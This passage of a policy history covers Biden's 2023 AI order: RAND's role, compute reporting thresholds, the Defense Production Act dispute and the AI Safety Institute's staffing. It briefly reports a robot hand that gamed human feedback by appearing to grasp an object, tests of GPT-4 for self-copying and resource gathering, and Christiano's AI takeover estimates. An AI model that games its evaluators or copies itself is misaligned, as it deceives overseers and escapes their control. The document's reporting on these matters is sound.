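The newer statement suggests that the White House started the conversation, whereas the older one says RAND made the first recommendations. Both could be true. An official who asks a think tank how to monitor large models has usually half decided to monitor them already, but may not know which models to include or what to ask for. Whoever answers those questions has real influence over the rule, even if the official asked first. Matheny and Alstott had left the White House only the year before, so some of the requests may have come from former colleagues.

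Bordelon did not think it unusual for people to leave the White House for a think tank and keep advising their old offices, but the movement behind them troubled him. He told Schreckinger that Open Philanthropy generally attached few conditions beyond the subject it wanted people to study, but that its money made Washington's policy experts reluctant to say publicly that existential risk was getting too much attention. He also thought there was too little evidence for some of the fears about frontier models. These are reasonable complaints about how think tanks choose their subjects, but they are not evidence of who wrote Section 4.

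Fox News also reported on a 2017 speech in which Matheny told an effective altruism audience that even "fairly junior positions" in government could "wield incredible influence", and that think tanks and contractors offered another way in. An unnamed former Defense Department official told Fox that Matheny had been placing like-minded people ever since. RAND replied that Matheny wanted a wide range of views in public policy and that existential threat was "not the lens" through which it approached AI. The speech is good evidence that Matheny wanted people with his concerns to influence government, and he was open about it. But he gave the speech six years before the order, so it isn't evidence about the order itself.

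### Cruz's comparison with Alstott's testimony

In his letter, Cruz makes the bigger claim that the order "captures all six of the policy recommendations" in Alstott's Senate testimony. Readers can check this by comparing the two texts.

| Alstott's proposal | What the order did |
|---|---|
| Owners of very large computing clusters report them, secure them and check who is using them | Required reports on clusters; sought identity checks only on foreign customers of cloud companies; set no security standard for clusters |
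| Developers of models above 10^26 operations protect them from theft | Used the same number at first, but only required developers to report their protections |
| Independent assessors review these models from before training until release, and the government can hold back unsafe ones | Required developers to report test results; gave nobody the power to hold back a model |
| Companies and agencies share safety problems under a safe harbor | Nothing equivalent in Section 4 |
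| Sellers of synthetic DNA, and of machines that make it, check their customers | Told the White House science office to write a framework encouraging customer checks |
| Sellers screen longer DNA orders for dangerous sequences | Encouraged screening, and told agencies to require it in the life-science research they fund |

Cruz overstated the match. The order contains weaker versions of four proposals and largely omits the safe harbor and the independent review. The review would have mattered most to companies, because a developer might have had to stop work until it fixed a problem. Alstott compared it to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches. If RAND wrote much of Section 4, it either asked the White House for less than Alstott asked Congress for or failed to get what it wanted.

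*Frontier AI Regulation* had already included the figure of 10^26, the shared detail that looks like the best clue. The idea about DNA screening was not new either, since the order told officials to build on existing government guidance. The timing is also a problem, because Alstott testified less than six weeks before the signing, when a draft of the order may well have existed. He could have been telling senators what he had already recommended to the White House, or what he had heard it was planning.

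Answers to some of Cruz's questions would have helped settle this. He asked for a full account of RAND's role and the names of everyone there who had worked on the order. The Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role in AI Czar Harris' Censorship* also lists a request for information on all of RAND's meetings with federal employees between June 1 and November 1, 2023. Cruz wanted answers by September 27, 2024.

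Cruz's theory about the motive is much weaker. He argued that the administration wanted AI rules to control what Americans could say and see, and that RAND had already helped it censor social media. He cited two contracts for misinformation research that the Department of Homeland Security gave RAND in 2021 and 2022. Yet none of Alstott's six proposals has anything to do with speech. The part of Section 4 closest to speech is on labeling AI-generated content, which Biden had his own reasons for wanting. Cruz also called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of Anthropic and OpenAI, when it was Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation.

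### Whose concerns the order carried

Most of the order has little to do with RAND or catastrophic risk. After the definitions, its main sections follow the eight principles Biden set out at the start.

| Section | Subject | Whose concerns | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Frontier models, biological weapons, cyberattacks, infrastructure | Catastrophic-risk experts, security officials | RAND's help documented; its share reported or inferred |
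| 4.5 | Labels for AI-generated content | Biden, consumer advocates | Biden's interest documented |
| 5.1 | Easier immigration for AI specialists | Technology companies, universities | Inferred |
| 5.2 | Research, patents, health and energy projects | Researchers, companies, agencies | Inferred |
| 5.3 | Competition | White House economic staff, smaller companies | Elizabeth Kelly's work documented |
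| 6 | Workers | Labor unions | Pressure documented; effect inferred |
| 7 | Civil rights | ACLU and similar groups | Pressure documented; effect inferred |
| 8 | Consumers and patients | Consumer advocates, economic staff | Kelly's work documented |
| 9 | Privacy | Civil liberties groups, economic staff | Kelly's work documented |
| 10 | Government hiring and use of AI | Agencies, the White House budget office | Earlier work on guidance documented |
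| 11 | International cooperation | Sullivan's team | Earlier G7 work documented |

Stanford HAI's *By the Numbers* (2023) counted 150 tasks in the order, assigned to more than 50 federal bodies. Of these, 23, or 15 percent, concerned safety standards and testing, critical infrastructure and cybersecurity, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Another 21 concerned hiring and keeping AI staff in government, the most of any single policy area. Civil rights also ranked near the top.

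So 15 percent is a reasonable upper limit on the catastrophic-risk experts' share, counting by tasks. It probably overstates what they added, because security officials or regulators would likely have wanted some of the 23 tasks anyway. These include a Treasury report on how banks should manage AI-related cyber risks and a trial of AI tools for finding flaws in the government's own software, neither of which appears in Alstott's testimony.

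Counting tasks understates the importance of Section 4, though. It contained the order's main demands on private companies, while much of the rest of the order directed agencies to write guidance, study something or hire people. Its tasks were also more likely to have deadlines. Stanford HAI found fixed dates for 90 percent of the tasks in Section 4, compared with 64 percent in the civil rights section and 50 percent in the sections on workers and privacy. The institute's earlier research on AI orders found that agencies had verifiably completed tasks with deadlines at a considerably higher rate than tasks without them.

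Even within Section 4, the experts did not get everything they wanted. Matheny and Alstott both favored licensing or something close to it, but the order created no licenses. It directed the Department of Homeland Security to recommend ways of regulating models that could help people build weapons, leaving the decision for later. Matheny had also warned about models whose weights, or parameters, anyone can download, saying that a single leak could be impossible to reverse. The White House acknowledged both "substantial security risks" and "substantial benefits to innovation" from such models, and gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and write a report.

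## How the order's reporting rule for large models worked

Biden's 2023 order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require developers of very large AI models to report to the government. The instruction is in Section 4.2, part of the section that RAND reportedly helped draft. The order did not require developers to be licensed, so the rule's value depended on what officials could learn from the reports and how early they could learn it.

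### Who had to report, and what

The reporting rule covered companies that were developing "potential dual-use foundation models" or had shown that they intended to (Federal Register, 2023). They had to describe any current or planned training and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected the weights. Anyone who copies the weights has the finished model without paying to train it, and can try to remove its safeguards.

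The reports also had to cover red-team tests and what the company had done about the results. Until NIST wrote its guidance on testing, companies had to report results only from tests they had chosen to run. The order's wording is less clear about what they would have to do after that. *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (Chilson, 2024) quotes a letter from twenty state attorneys general, who thought companies would then have to run tests as well as report them.

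Owners of very large computing clusters, including private individuals, had the simpler duty of reporting where each cluster was and how much computing power it had.

Biden used a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, for foreign customers of American cloud companies. He invoked it together with a national emergency over cyberattacks that dates from 2015, and told Commerce to propose regulations that would make the companies report when a foreigner used their machines to train a large model capable of helping with cyberattacks. Their foreign resellers would have to check customers' identities. He cited only the Defense Production Act for the domestic reports and named no emergency, which critics objected to.

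### The thresholds

The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model covered size, broad training data and dangerous abilities. It also said that such a model "generally" learned by self-supervision, which means predicting missing pieces of its training data instead of studying examples that people have labeled. A developer can count a model's parameters in advance but can't be sure how dangerous it is until it exists.

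Biden therefore set temporary numerical cutoffs. He told Commerce to replace them after consulting the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and to keep the new ones up to date.

The general cutoff for models was 10^26 operations of training compute, where an operation is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins, the cutoff was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The rule also covered a computing cluster if its machines sat in a single data center, had network connections faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second for AI training.

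### A worked example

Engineers estimate training compute with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a small unit of data, such as a word or part of a word. Processing each token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

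OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the formula gives 3.15 × 10^23 operations. This closely matches the published figure of 3.14 × 10^23 cited in *The AI Executive Order*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The cutoff is about 318 times higher.

A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, roughly the size of the largest one Meta released in 2024, also falls below it:

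6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

That is a little over a third of the cutoff. A model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens crosses it:

6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26

AI chips usually multiply and add in a single step. A developer who counted that step as one operation would get 6 × 10^25 for the larger model and would not report it. In September 2024, Commerce proposed a rule specifying that the step counts as two operations.

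A cluster running at exactly 10^20 operations per second would take 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days, to reach the general cutoff of 10^26 operations at full use. Real training runs fall well short of full use, and at 40 percent the same job would take about 29 days. A cluster half as fast would fall outside the cluster rule, but at full use it could still train a model that the developer would have to report in about 23 days.

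About 50,500 of Nvidia's H100s, a leading AI chip in 2023, would reach the threshold for such a cluster. This assumes the peak speed that Morrison Foerster gives for the H100, 1,979 trillion operations per second at a common level of numerical precision. That speed depends on sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a calculation. Commerce later proposed to ignore sparsity, which would halve the H100's counted speed and raise the number of chips needed to about 101,000.

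The formula also shows that the cutoffs don't match the legal definition. Morrison Foerster noticed that the cutoffs applied to "any" model, whereas the required disclosures concerned only dual-use foundation models. The firm thought the likely explanation was that every model above a cutoff must be a dual-use foundation model. That is plausible for a very large chatbot, but less so for a biological model. A model with five billion parameters, trained on four trillion tokens of DNA, would use 1.2 × 10^23 operations and cross the biological cutoff. But it would have too few parameters to meet the definition, and its training data would hardly be "broad".

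### Why compute, and where it fails

The main advantage of compute is that a developer can estimate it before training starts. Developers can't test for dangerous abilities until a model exists, and by then a thief may already have had a chance to steal it. Compute is also a fair guide to ability among models built with similar methods, because bigger models trained on more data have generally done better at most tasks. A very high cutoff also spares small companies, which can't afford such large training runs. According to a secondhand account reported by Time and cited by Morrison Foerster, an official at a briefing on the order said the cutoff was meant to miss existing models and would probably catch the next generation.

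A compute threshold can miss dangerous models because it measures what goes into a model rather than what the model can do. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, an ability that took 10^26 operations in 2023 would take a tenth of that a little over three years later. A developer could then train an equally dangerous model without having to report it.

A total for training also leaves out the computing a model does when it answers questions. Commerce's definition of training included fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through feedback on its answers, but not this computing. On September 12, 2024, the day after Commerce's proposed rule appeared in the Federal Register, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model built to reason at length before answering.

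Small specialized models are another gap. Biden tried to address them with a lower threshold for biology, but he set no equivalent for chemistry or for models trained mainly on computer code. Morrison Foerster also expected some companies to aim just below the threshold, noting that Nvidia had designed chips to fall just under an earlier export limit. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected to compute thresholds on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank.

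Supporters of compute cutoffs usually accept that the cutoffs are crude, but argue that they only determine which companies officials should question. The test results then give a better idea of whether a model is dangerous. If a harmless model exceeds the cutoff, its developer has to do some paperwork. This is a good answer to complaints about false alarms, but it doesn't help with dangerous models that fall below the cutoff. For those, the order relied on the Commerce Department to revise the cutoffs.

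Commerce would have had to decide whether to raise or lower the reporting cutoff. It suggested in its proposal that updates might limit how many more companies had to report as the industry grew, which implies raising the cutoff. But to catch more efficient models, Commerce would have had to lower it. Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2026 avoids this particular problem by selecting models for their hacking ability.

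### The first reports

Commerce issued a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, two days before Biden's deadline. It went to companies the department had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models, according to the proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024). Three days later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) said the government had used the Defense Production Act to "compel" reports, "especially AI safety test results". Ben Buchanan, by then the White House's special adviser on AI, said the aim was "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public", according to Mintz's *Biden’s AI Executive Order Achieves First Major Milestones (AI EO January Update)* (2024).

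The public has not seen what the companies wrote. The act forbids the government to publish such information unless the president decides that withholding it would be contrary to the national defense. This protects trade secrets, but outsiders can't judge whether officials learned anything from the reports. Commerce still thought in September that the general cutoff exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", so officials probably learned more from the first reports about plans and security than about finished models.

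### The proposed quarterly rule

On September 9, 2024, Commerce proposed replacing the single survey with regular reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) called the January survey a pilot. Alan Estevez, who led the bureau, presented the proposal as an extension of the bureau's long-running surveys of defense industries.

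Each quarter, a developer would have had to email the bureau about any training run or cluster above the cutoffs, including those it planned for the next six months. A notice due on April 15, for example, would have covered plans up to October 15. The bureau would then have sent detailed questions. The developer would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete an inadequate answer, and seven days to respond to requests for clarification. A developer with nothing new to report would have had to confirm that for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting.

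Commerce kept the main cutoff but changed several other details:

| | 2023 order | September 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 operations | Same |
| Biological models | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster speed | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20, ignoring sparsity |
| Cluster network | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
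| Cluster location | Single data center | No such condition |
| Who reports on models | Companies | Any covered US person, including individuals and universities |

Without the single-site condition, the rule could have covered a cluster spread across several buildings. The faster network requirement would have excluded some clusters that the order covered.

Commerce also expanded its questions to cover "other information pertaining to the safety and reliability" of models and any activities or risks that raised national security concerns. The department attributed this addition to Section 4.2, but it isn't in the text of Biden's order. A company worried about open-ended demands from officials would have had reason to object.

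Still, Commerce expected few companies to report. It estimated that between zero and 15 exceeded the cutoffs, all of them wealthy technology companies. It also estimated that new respondents would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the survey. If 15 companies shared that work equally, each would spend about 330 hours, roughly two months of one employee's time. The estimate covered the survey but not any spending on better security or more testing.

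These figures make some of the political criticism look exaggerated. Ted Cruz ignored the cutoffs when he wrote, in a September 2024 letter to RAND published by the Senate Commerce Committee, that officials could monitor "all companies developing, or even considering developing, an AI model". Representative Nancy Mace objected more narrowly that developers had to tell the government if they were even considering a new system, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Mace Opens Second Hearing on White House Overreach on AI* (2024). The order's phrase "demonstrating an intent to develop" was vague. Commerce's six-month window made it more definite, though companies would still have had to disclose plans they might later drop.

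Comments on the proposal closed on October 11. *Defense Production Act* (2024), from the conservative advocacy group Americans for Prosperity, describes a comment in which the group's foundation asked Commerce to withdraw the rule. The rule was still unfinished in mid-November, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. Commerce never made the rule final, and in January Trump revoked the order behind it. That ended Biden's instruction to collect the reports, but Commerce kept its power to gather information under the Defense Production Act, which Barack Obama had delegated to it in a separate order in 2012.

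### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War. Title I lets the president put government contracts ahead of private ones, and Title III lets him pay companies to expand production. Title VII includes a less familiar power to demand information. When Biden signed the order, he did not say which provision he was using, as Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) noted. Commerce later relied on Section 705, which is in Title VII.

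Section 705 lets the president obtain reports "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" if he considers them necessary or appropriate to administer the act. It specifically covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. The bureau had long used it to survey particular industries. The bureau last surveyed AI in 1994, according to a July 2024 memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI, *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*.

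Republicans objected almost at once. Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023) reports that Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers called Biden inconsistent for using the act on AI but not to speed up environmental permits for semiconductor production. Her complaint was more political than legal. On January 26, 2024, the day Commerce issued its survey, the Americans for Prosperity Foundation sued for records about why the government had invoked the act, but it did not ask a court to block the reports (Americans for Prosperity, *AFP Foundation Files Lawsuit Over President Biden’s AI Overreach*, 2024).

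Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, made a fuller legal case to a House subcommittee that March. He argued that the act exists to increase defense production, and that new burdens on AI developers would do the opposite. He said Biden's approach would mainly produce "reams of filings" and a precedent for presidents to regulate the economy on their own. He added that Congress was already considering dozens of AI bills, and that AI was not an emergency.

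The Institute for Law & AI called the arguments about production and emergencies "legally dubious", and the statute gives some support for that view. Section 705 lets the government gather information, and a survey can help defense planning without increasing production. The act's statement of policy also covers defense needs in "peacetime". Bills pending in Congress don't cancel a power that Congress has already granted, so Chilson's argument depends on showing that the 1950 act did not grant this power.

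In the proposed rule, Commerce justified the reporting requirement by noting that manufacturers already used AI in military equipment, signals intelligence and cybersecurity, and might need frontier models to keep up with foreign competitors. Officials therefore needed to know which American companies could build such models, and whether the models were reliable and secure enough for military use. They also wanted to know what an enemy could do with the models, so they could prepare defenses.

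This is a convincing reason to count developers and ask about their security, but a less natural one for asking whether a model could copy itself. Commerce argued that the government might need to invest in defenses against such dangers, but Buchanan had described the purpose as making sure AI was safe for the public. A judge might well have asked whether the White House really intended a survey of military suppliers.

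In *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the Mercatus Center, Mehra (2025) made a more careful case based on this weakness. Mehra accepted that Section 705 gives the president broad discretion, but argued that it can be used only to carry out the act's purposes, so each demand for information needs a clear connection to national defense. Mehra also raised the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA*. Under that doctrine, courts hesitate to find powers of great economic or political importance in unclear statutes.

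Mehra's argument about cost is hard to assess, because the brief gives no dollar figures and Commerce estimated only paperwork. The argument about purpose has a clearer problem. Mehra quoted passages on labeling, fraud and discrimination from the order's general opening sections to show what the reports were for, but Section 4.2 itself refers to national defense and critical infrastructure, and the act's definition of national defense includes protecting such infrastructure. Mehra also thought courts would probably let a president make AI companies disclose security weaknesses to guard against foreign adversaries, and much of what Biden asked about protecting training and weights comes close to that kind of disclosure.

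The Institute for Law & AI worried instead that Biden wanted reports indefinitely, whereas earlier surveys had each covered an industry at a single point in time. When Congress renewed the act in 1992, President George H. W. Bush had warned that collecting such data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of business owners and workers. His remark had no legal force, but it shows that Biden was using Section 705 more aggressively than earlier presidents had. Nobody had sued to stop the reports by July 2024, and the order's revocation six months later left the legal question unsettled.

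The Defense Production Act came up again in 2026, when Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, threatened to use it against Anthropic. According to an article in Lawfare, a legal publication, he probably meant Title I, a much stronger power than the one Biden had used. Biden's precedent made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the act did not apply to AI at all, but it did not make every demand lawful. Another Lawfare article that year discussed whether a president could require the government to vet new models. It listed three possible statutes and quickly dismissed all but the Defense Production Act.

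## Founding and staffing the AI Safety Institute

One Commerce bureau collected reports on large models, while another part of the department had to work out how to test them. Commerce said in *Department of Commerce to Undertake Key Responsibilities*, on October 30, 2023, that it would combine reporting requirements with voluntary measures and its own skill in evaluation. Two days later Vice President Harris, who was in Britain for the Bletchley Park summit, announced the AI Safety Institute, which would do much of the evaluation.

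Biden's order gave tasks to the Commerce Department, which set up the institute to carry them out. Some reporters and members of Congress wrote instead that the order itself created the institute.

### The mandate

Commerce and the White House each published a description of the institute on November 1. According to Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), the institute would lead the government's work on AI safety and trust, "particularly for evaluating the most advanced AI models". It would help develop standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, and would give researchers test environments for studying both "emerging AI risks" and "known impacts".

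According to the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023), the institute was to build on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework by creating tools and benchmarks for "dangerous capabilities", and to run its own red-team attacks on models. It was also to write technical guidance for regulators considering rules on watermarks, algorithmic discrimination, transparency or privacy. An expert on biased hiring software and an expert on biological weapons could both have read this as a plan for the institute they wanted.

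In practice the institute's leaders chose the narrower job. The Commerce Department's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, published in May 2024, summarizes their plans for the science of AI safety, testing, guidance and cooperation with other countries. It does not mention discrimination or privacy. Two months later the director, Elizabeth Kelly, agreed with an interviewer at CSIS that the institute was concentrating on frontier models. Existing regulators would handle older uses of AI. This division of labor was sensible in principle, but it meant the regulators could expect less of the technical help the White House had promised them.

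### Research money and the House Science Committee

The institute's first dispute was about grants. On November 2, the day after Harris's announcement, NIST officials told House Science Committee staff that the agency intended to fund AI safety research at two outside groups. Heather Vaughan, a spokesperson for the committee's chairman, Frank Lucas, described the conversation in Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* and said there had been no public notice of the money and no apparent competition for it. NIST then left the plan out of a public listening session on November 17 and a briefing for congressional staff on December 11.

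On December 14 Lucas, a Republican, and Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, to ask for a briefing on how the institute would choose recipients and use its funds. Four subcommittee leaders also signed the letter, bringing the total to three members from each party, according to the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023). Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* (2023) also describes the letter as a request for details about oversight.

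Much of the letter criticized AI safety research. The six members wrote that its findings were "often self-referential" and had not improved in response to outside experts' criticism, and that researchers disagreed about basic definitions. They complained that some groups kept their evidence secret. They thought that good tests of large language models could take years to develop and that NIST should not rush.

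They did not name the two groups. An AI researcher and a policy specialist at a large technology company, both anonymous, told Politico that one was RAND. The letter mentioned RAND only in a footnote, which cited a RAND report on AI and biological threats as an example of work that had not gone through academic peer review. Vaughan would not confirm or deny that RAND was a planned recipient, and RAND did not answer questions about a partnership. NIST said it was "exploring options for a competitive process" and had not decided anything. At most, this is evidence of a plan to pay RAND, not of a payment.

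The complaint about procedure was still strong. NIST already had two recipients in mind one day after the public first heard of the institute. If Politico's sources were right, one of those recipients had just helped the White House write the order that gave NIST the work. The sources may have had their own motives, since a large technology company has an interest in who designs tests of its models, but Vaughan's account of the meetings doesn't depend on those sources.

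The scientific complaint is harder to judge. Rumman Chowdhury, a co-founder of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, told Politico that Congress was noticing "ideological and political perspectives wrapped up in scientific language". But RAND was willing to publish a result that undercut its own researcher's warning. In September 2023, RAND's Jeff Alstott told senators that existing models could assist biological attacks. In January 2024, RAND published an experiment in which teams planned such attacks with or without a chatbot's help, and it found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. Because the warning came before this result, the episode also supports the six members' advice to wait for evidence.

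The signers were not trying to close the institute. In February 2024 three of them, Haley Stevens, Jay Obernolte and Lofgren, asked the House Appropriations Committee for another $10 million to establish it, according to *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (Office of Rep. Haley Stevens, 2024).

### The first leaders

The institute had no director for its first three months. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Kelly and Elham Tabassi in February 2024 and five more on April 16. The Department of Commerce gave each a fairly specific job.

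| Leader and post | Background | Announced task |
|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly, director | Lawyer; White House adviser on financial regulation and technology | Manage the institute and coordinate with other agencies |
| Elham Tabassi, chief technology officer | Senior NIST scientist; led work on the AI Risk Management Framework | Lead technical programs, including research and model evaluations |
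| Paul Christiano, head of AI safety | Alignment researcher, formerly at OpenAI | Design and conduct tests of frontier models |
| Adam Russell, chief vision officer | Anthropologist; ran research programs for the military and intelligence agencies | Shape the institute's strategy and explain it publicly |
| Mara Campbell, acting chief operating officer and chief of staff | Lawyer; managed operations at Commerce's Economic Development Administration | Run staff and operations |
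| Rob Reich, senior adviser | Stanford political scientist, on public service leave | Lead work with civil society groups |
| Mark Latonero, head of international engagement | Deputy director of the White House's National AI Initiative Office | Work with other countries on tests and standards |

Kelly and Latonero had both helped write Biden's order, which they were now carrying out. Kelly had also helped start a company and stayed until it was sold, and she told CSIS that she wanted to build a "nimble startup" inside the government. Campbell, by contrast, had managed internal operations for 300 people in a headquarters and six regional offices. She had also worked on the government's COVID response.

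Russell's career is the least obvious fit. His doctorate was in social anthropology, and at IARPA, which Jason Matheny once directed, he started programs on measuring trust. At the University of Maryland he had studied forecasting and how people work with AI. These subjects were useful to an institute that had to persuade companies and the public to trust its results, but they are not closely related to research on catastrophic risk.

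Christiano may have been the only catastrophic-risk researcher among the seven, but he was in charge of the tests that experts worried about catastrophic risk most wanted. His job overlapped with Tabassi's. In February Commerce had made her responsible for evaluations of advanced language models, and in April it told Christiano to design and conduct tests of frontier models. Commerce didn't say in the announcements who would decide if the two disagreed.

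For positions below this level, Kelly said she was recruiting researchers from MIT and Stanford to work with NIST's scientists. The institute also set up in the San Francisco Bay Area, partly to find more staff. That put it near OpenAI, Anthropic, and the small safety organizations around Berkeley.

### Christiano's research

Christiano is best known for his part in developing reinforcement learning from human feedback. The method is for goals that people can recognize but can't easily define. A model produces two answers, and a person picks the better one. After many such choices, engineers train a second model, called a reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts what people will prefer. A common version uses this formula:

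chance that a person prefers A to B = e^(score of A) ÷ (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of winning. If A scores one point higher than B, its chance rises to about 73 percent. Training then adjusts the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used about 900 human choices to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is very hard to specify in code. OpenAI later used the method to train ChatGPT. Kelly called it a key driver of both AI development and AI safety. The two are hard to separate here because a chatbot that follows instructions is safer and also sells better.

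The method rewards whatever looks good to the judge. In one early experiment, a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it only seemed to be holding the object. A human can catch this by looking from another angle, but alignment researchers worry about systems whose work is too complicated for people to check at all.

According to *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'* (Bove, 2023), Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to study such problems theoretically, and he thought the company "isn't the best" place for that work. The testing project he started at his Alignment Research Center later became a separate organization, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). He was therefore one of the few people who had organized the kind of testing the institute wanted to do.

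NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024) lists his duties as designing and conducting tests of frontier models, with a focus on "capabilities of national security concern". He would also contribute guidance on how to run such tests and on how developers could reduce the risks. He was already well known for estimating the chance that AI would end civilization, though this was not one of his listed duties.

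### His estimates of disaster

On the *Bankless* podcast in April 2023, Christiano said the chance of "doom" might rise to about 50-50 shortly after AI systems reached human level. He also gave a 10 to 20 percent chance of an AI takeover in which many or most people die. The two figures describe different events, but news stories often treated them as one or used only the larger. When Commerce announced his appointment a year later, SiliconANGLE (2024) repeated the 50-50 figure and said others had called him a former "AI doomer".

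Christiano also published a more exact set of numbers, which *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* reproduces.

| Event | Probability | How he divided it |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over | 22% | 15% by AI that humans build; 7% by smarter AI that those systems build later |
| Most humans die within 10 years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover; 9% for other reasons, such as a more destructive war |
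| Humanity has irreversibly "messed up" its future within 10 years of powerful AI | 46% | The 22% and the 9% above; 15% in other ways, such as a permanent dystopia |

He defined powerful AI as AI that could make human labor obsolete, and "most" as more than half. The rows overlap, so adding them would count some disasters twice. The ten years start only once someone has built such an AI, so the rows don't show when any of this might happen.

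His written estimate of 46 percent corresponds to the "50-50" remark. It is more than twice his estimate of the chance that most people would die, because he thought humanity could survive and still lose control of its future.

He called these numbers best guesses, said he might answer 33 percent one day and 66 percent another, and advised people not to defer to them. He wrote that only the 15 percent, his estimate for a takeover by human-built systems, had much to do with his job. He also thought that prevention work made a large difference. If nobody tried to avoid such a takeover, he would have put the chance at about 50 percent.

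### The reported staff revolt

In March 2024, VentureBeat reported that NIST staff, including scientists, had threatened to resign over Christiano's expected appointment, which was officially announced some weeks later. VentureBeat cited "at least two" anonymous sources with direct knowledge of the situation. The article doesn't identify the staff or give their number, and it doesn't make clear whether the sources worked at NIST.

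The reported fear was that Christiano's ties to effective altruism and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity and integrity. One source also alleged that officials had rushed him through the hiring process and that nobody had known about it until that day. Raimondo was said to have chosen him directly. If so, that would be a reasonable cause for complaint whatever Christiano believed, because VentureBeat described the job as non-political, and Cabinet secretaries don't usually fill such jobs themselves.

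VentureBeat asked Raimondo, Kelly and Christiano for comment but had no replies when it published. The only named person to discuss the dispute was Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group. He called Christiano "extremely qualified" for the order's work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and wrote on X that the order's tight deadlines required quick hiring. He also sympathized with the scientists, saying that NIST was used to careful measurement and now had to evaluate "hypothetical risks from general purpose models". He hoped Raimondo would reconsider if one appointment would lead the agency's best scientists to leave.

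Christiano's appointment went ahead. On April 16 Locascio, who ran NIST, said she was "very pleased to welcome these talented experts", according to the Department of Commerce. No resignation over the appointment has come to light since. The sources were right that Christiano was about to get the job, so they evidently had some knowledge of what was happening inside the department. Their story is fair evidence that the choice upset people there, but the word "revolt", now commonly used for it, implies that many staff objected, and nobody has said how many did.

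### Whether his views compromised the science

Critics needed to show more than that Christiano feared AI. People who study epidemics often fear them, and that fear doesn't make their measurements wrong. But Christiano's fear could still affect what he tested, how he designed the tests or how he described the results.

The White House had set much of the institute's subject matter before Christiano's appointment. Biden's order had listed weapons, cyberattacks and escape from human control five months earlier, and the White House had also put dangerous capabilities in the institute's mandate. Christiano would still have had some freedom to set priorities among these subjects. He saw a 15 percent chance of AI takeover, so with a small staff he might have spent more time on whether a model could copy itself than a NIST cryptographer in the same job would have.

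His record offers a little evidence about how he would report results. In March 2023 OpenAI said that the Alignment Research Center's testers had examined early versions of GPT-4 and found them ineffective at copying themselves and gathering resources on their own. A group determined to spread alarm would have been reluctant to report that. But the models failed fairly clearly, so the case doesn't show how he would have reported an ambiguous result.

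Kaushik's praise also needs some qualification, because Christiano's degrees are in mathematics and computer science. He knew how to find out what a model could do, but he would have needed biologists and chemists to judge whether its answers were dangerous. Kelly planned to get that knowledge from other agencies, including the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security. This would also have let people with different assumptions check his work.

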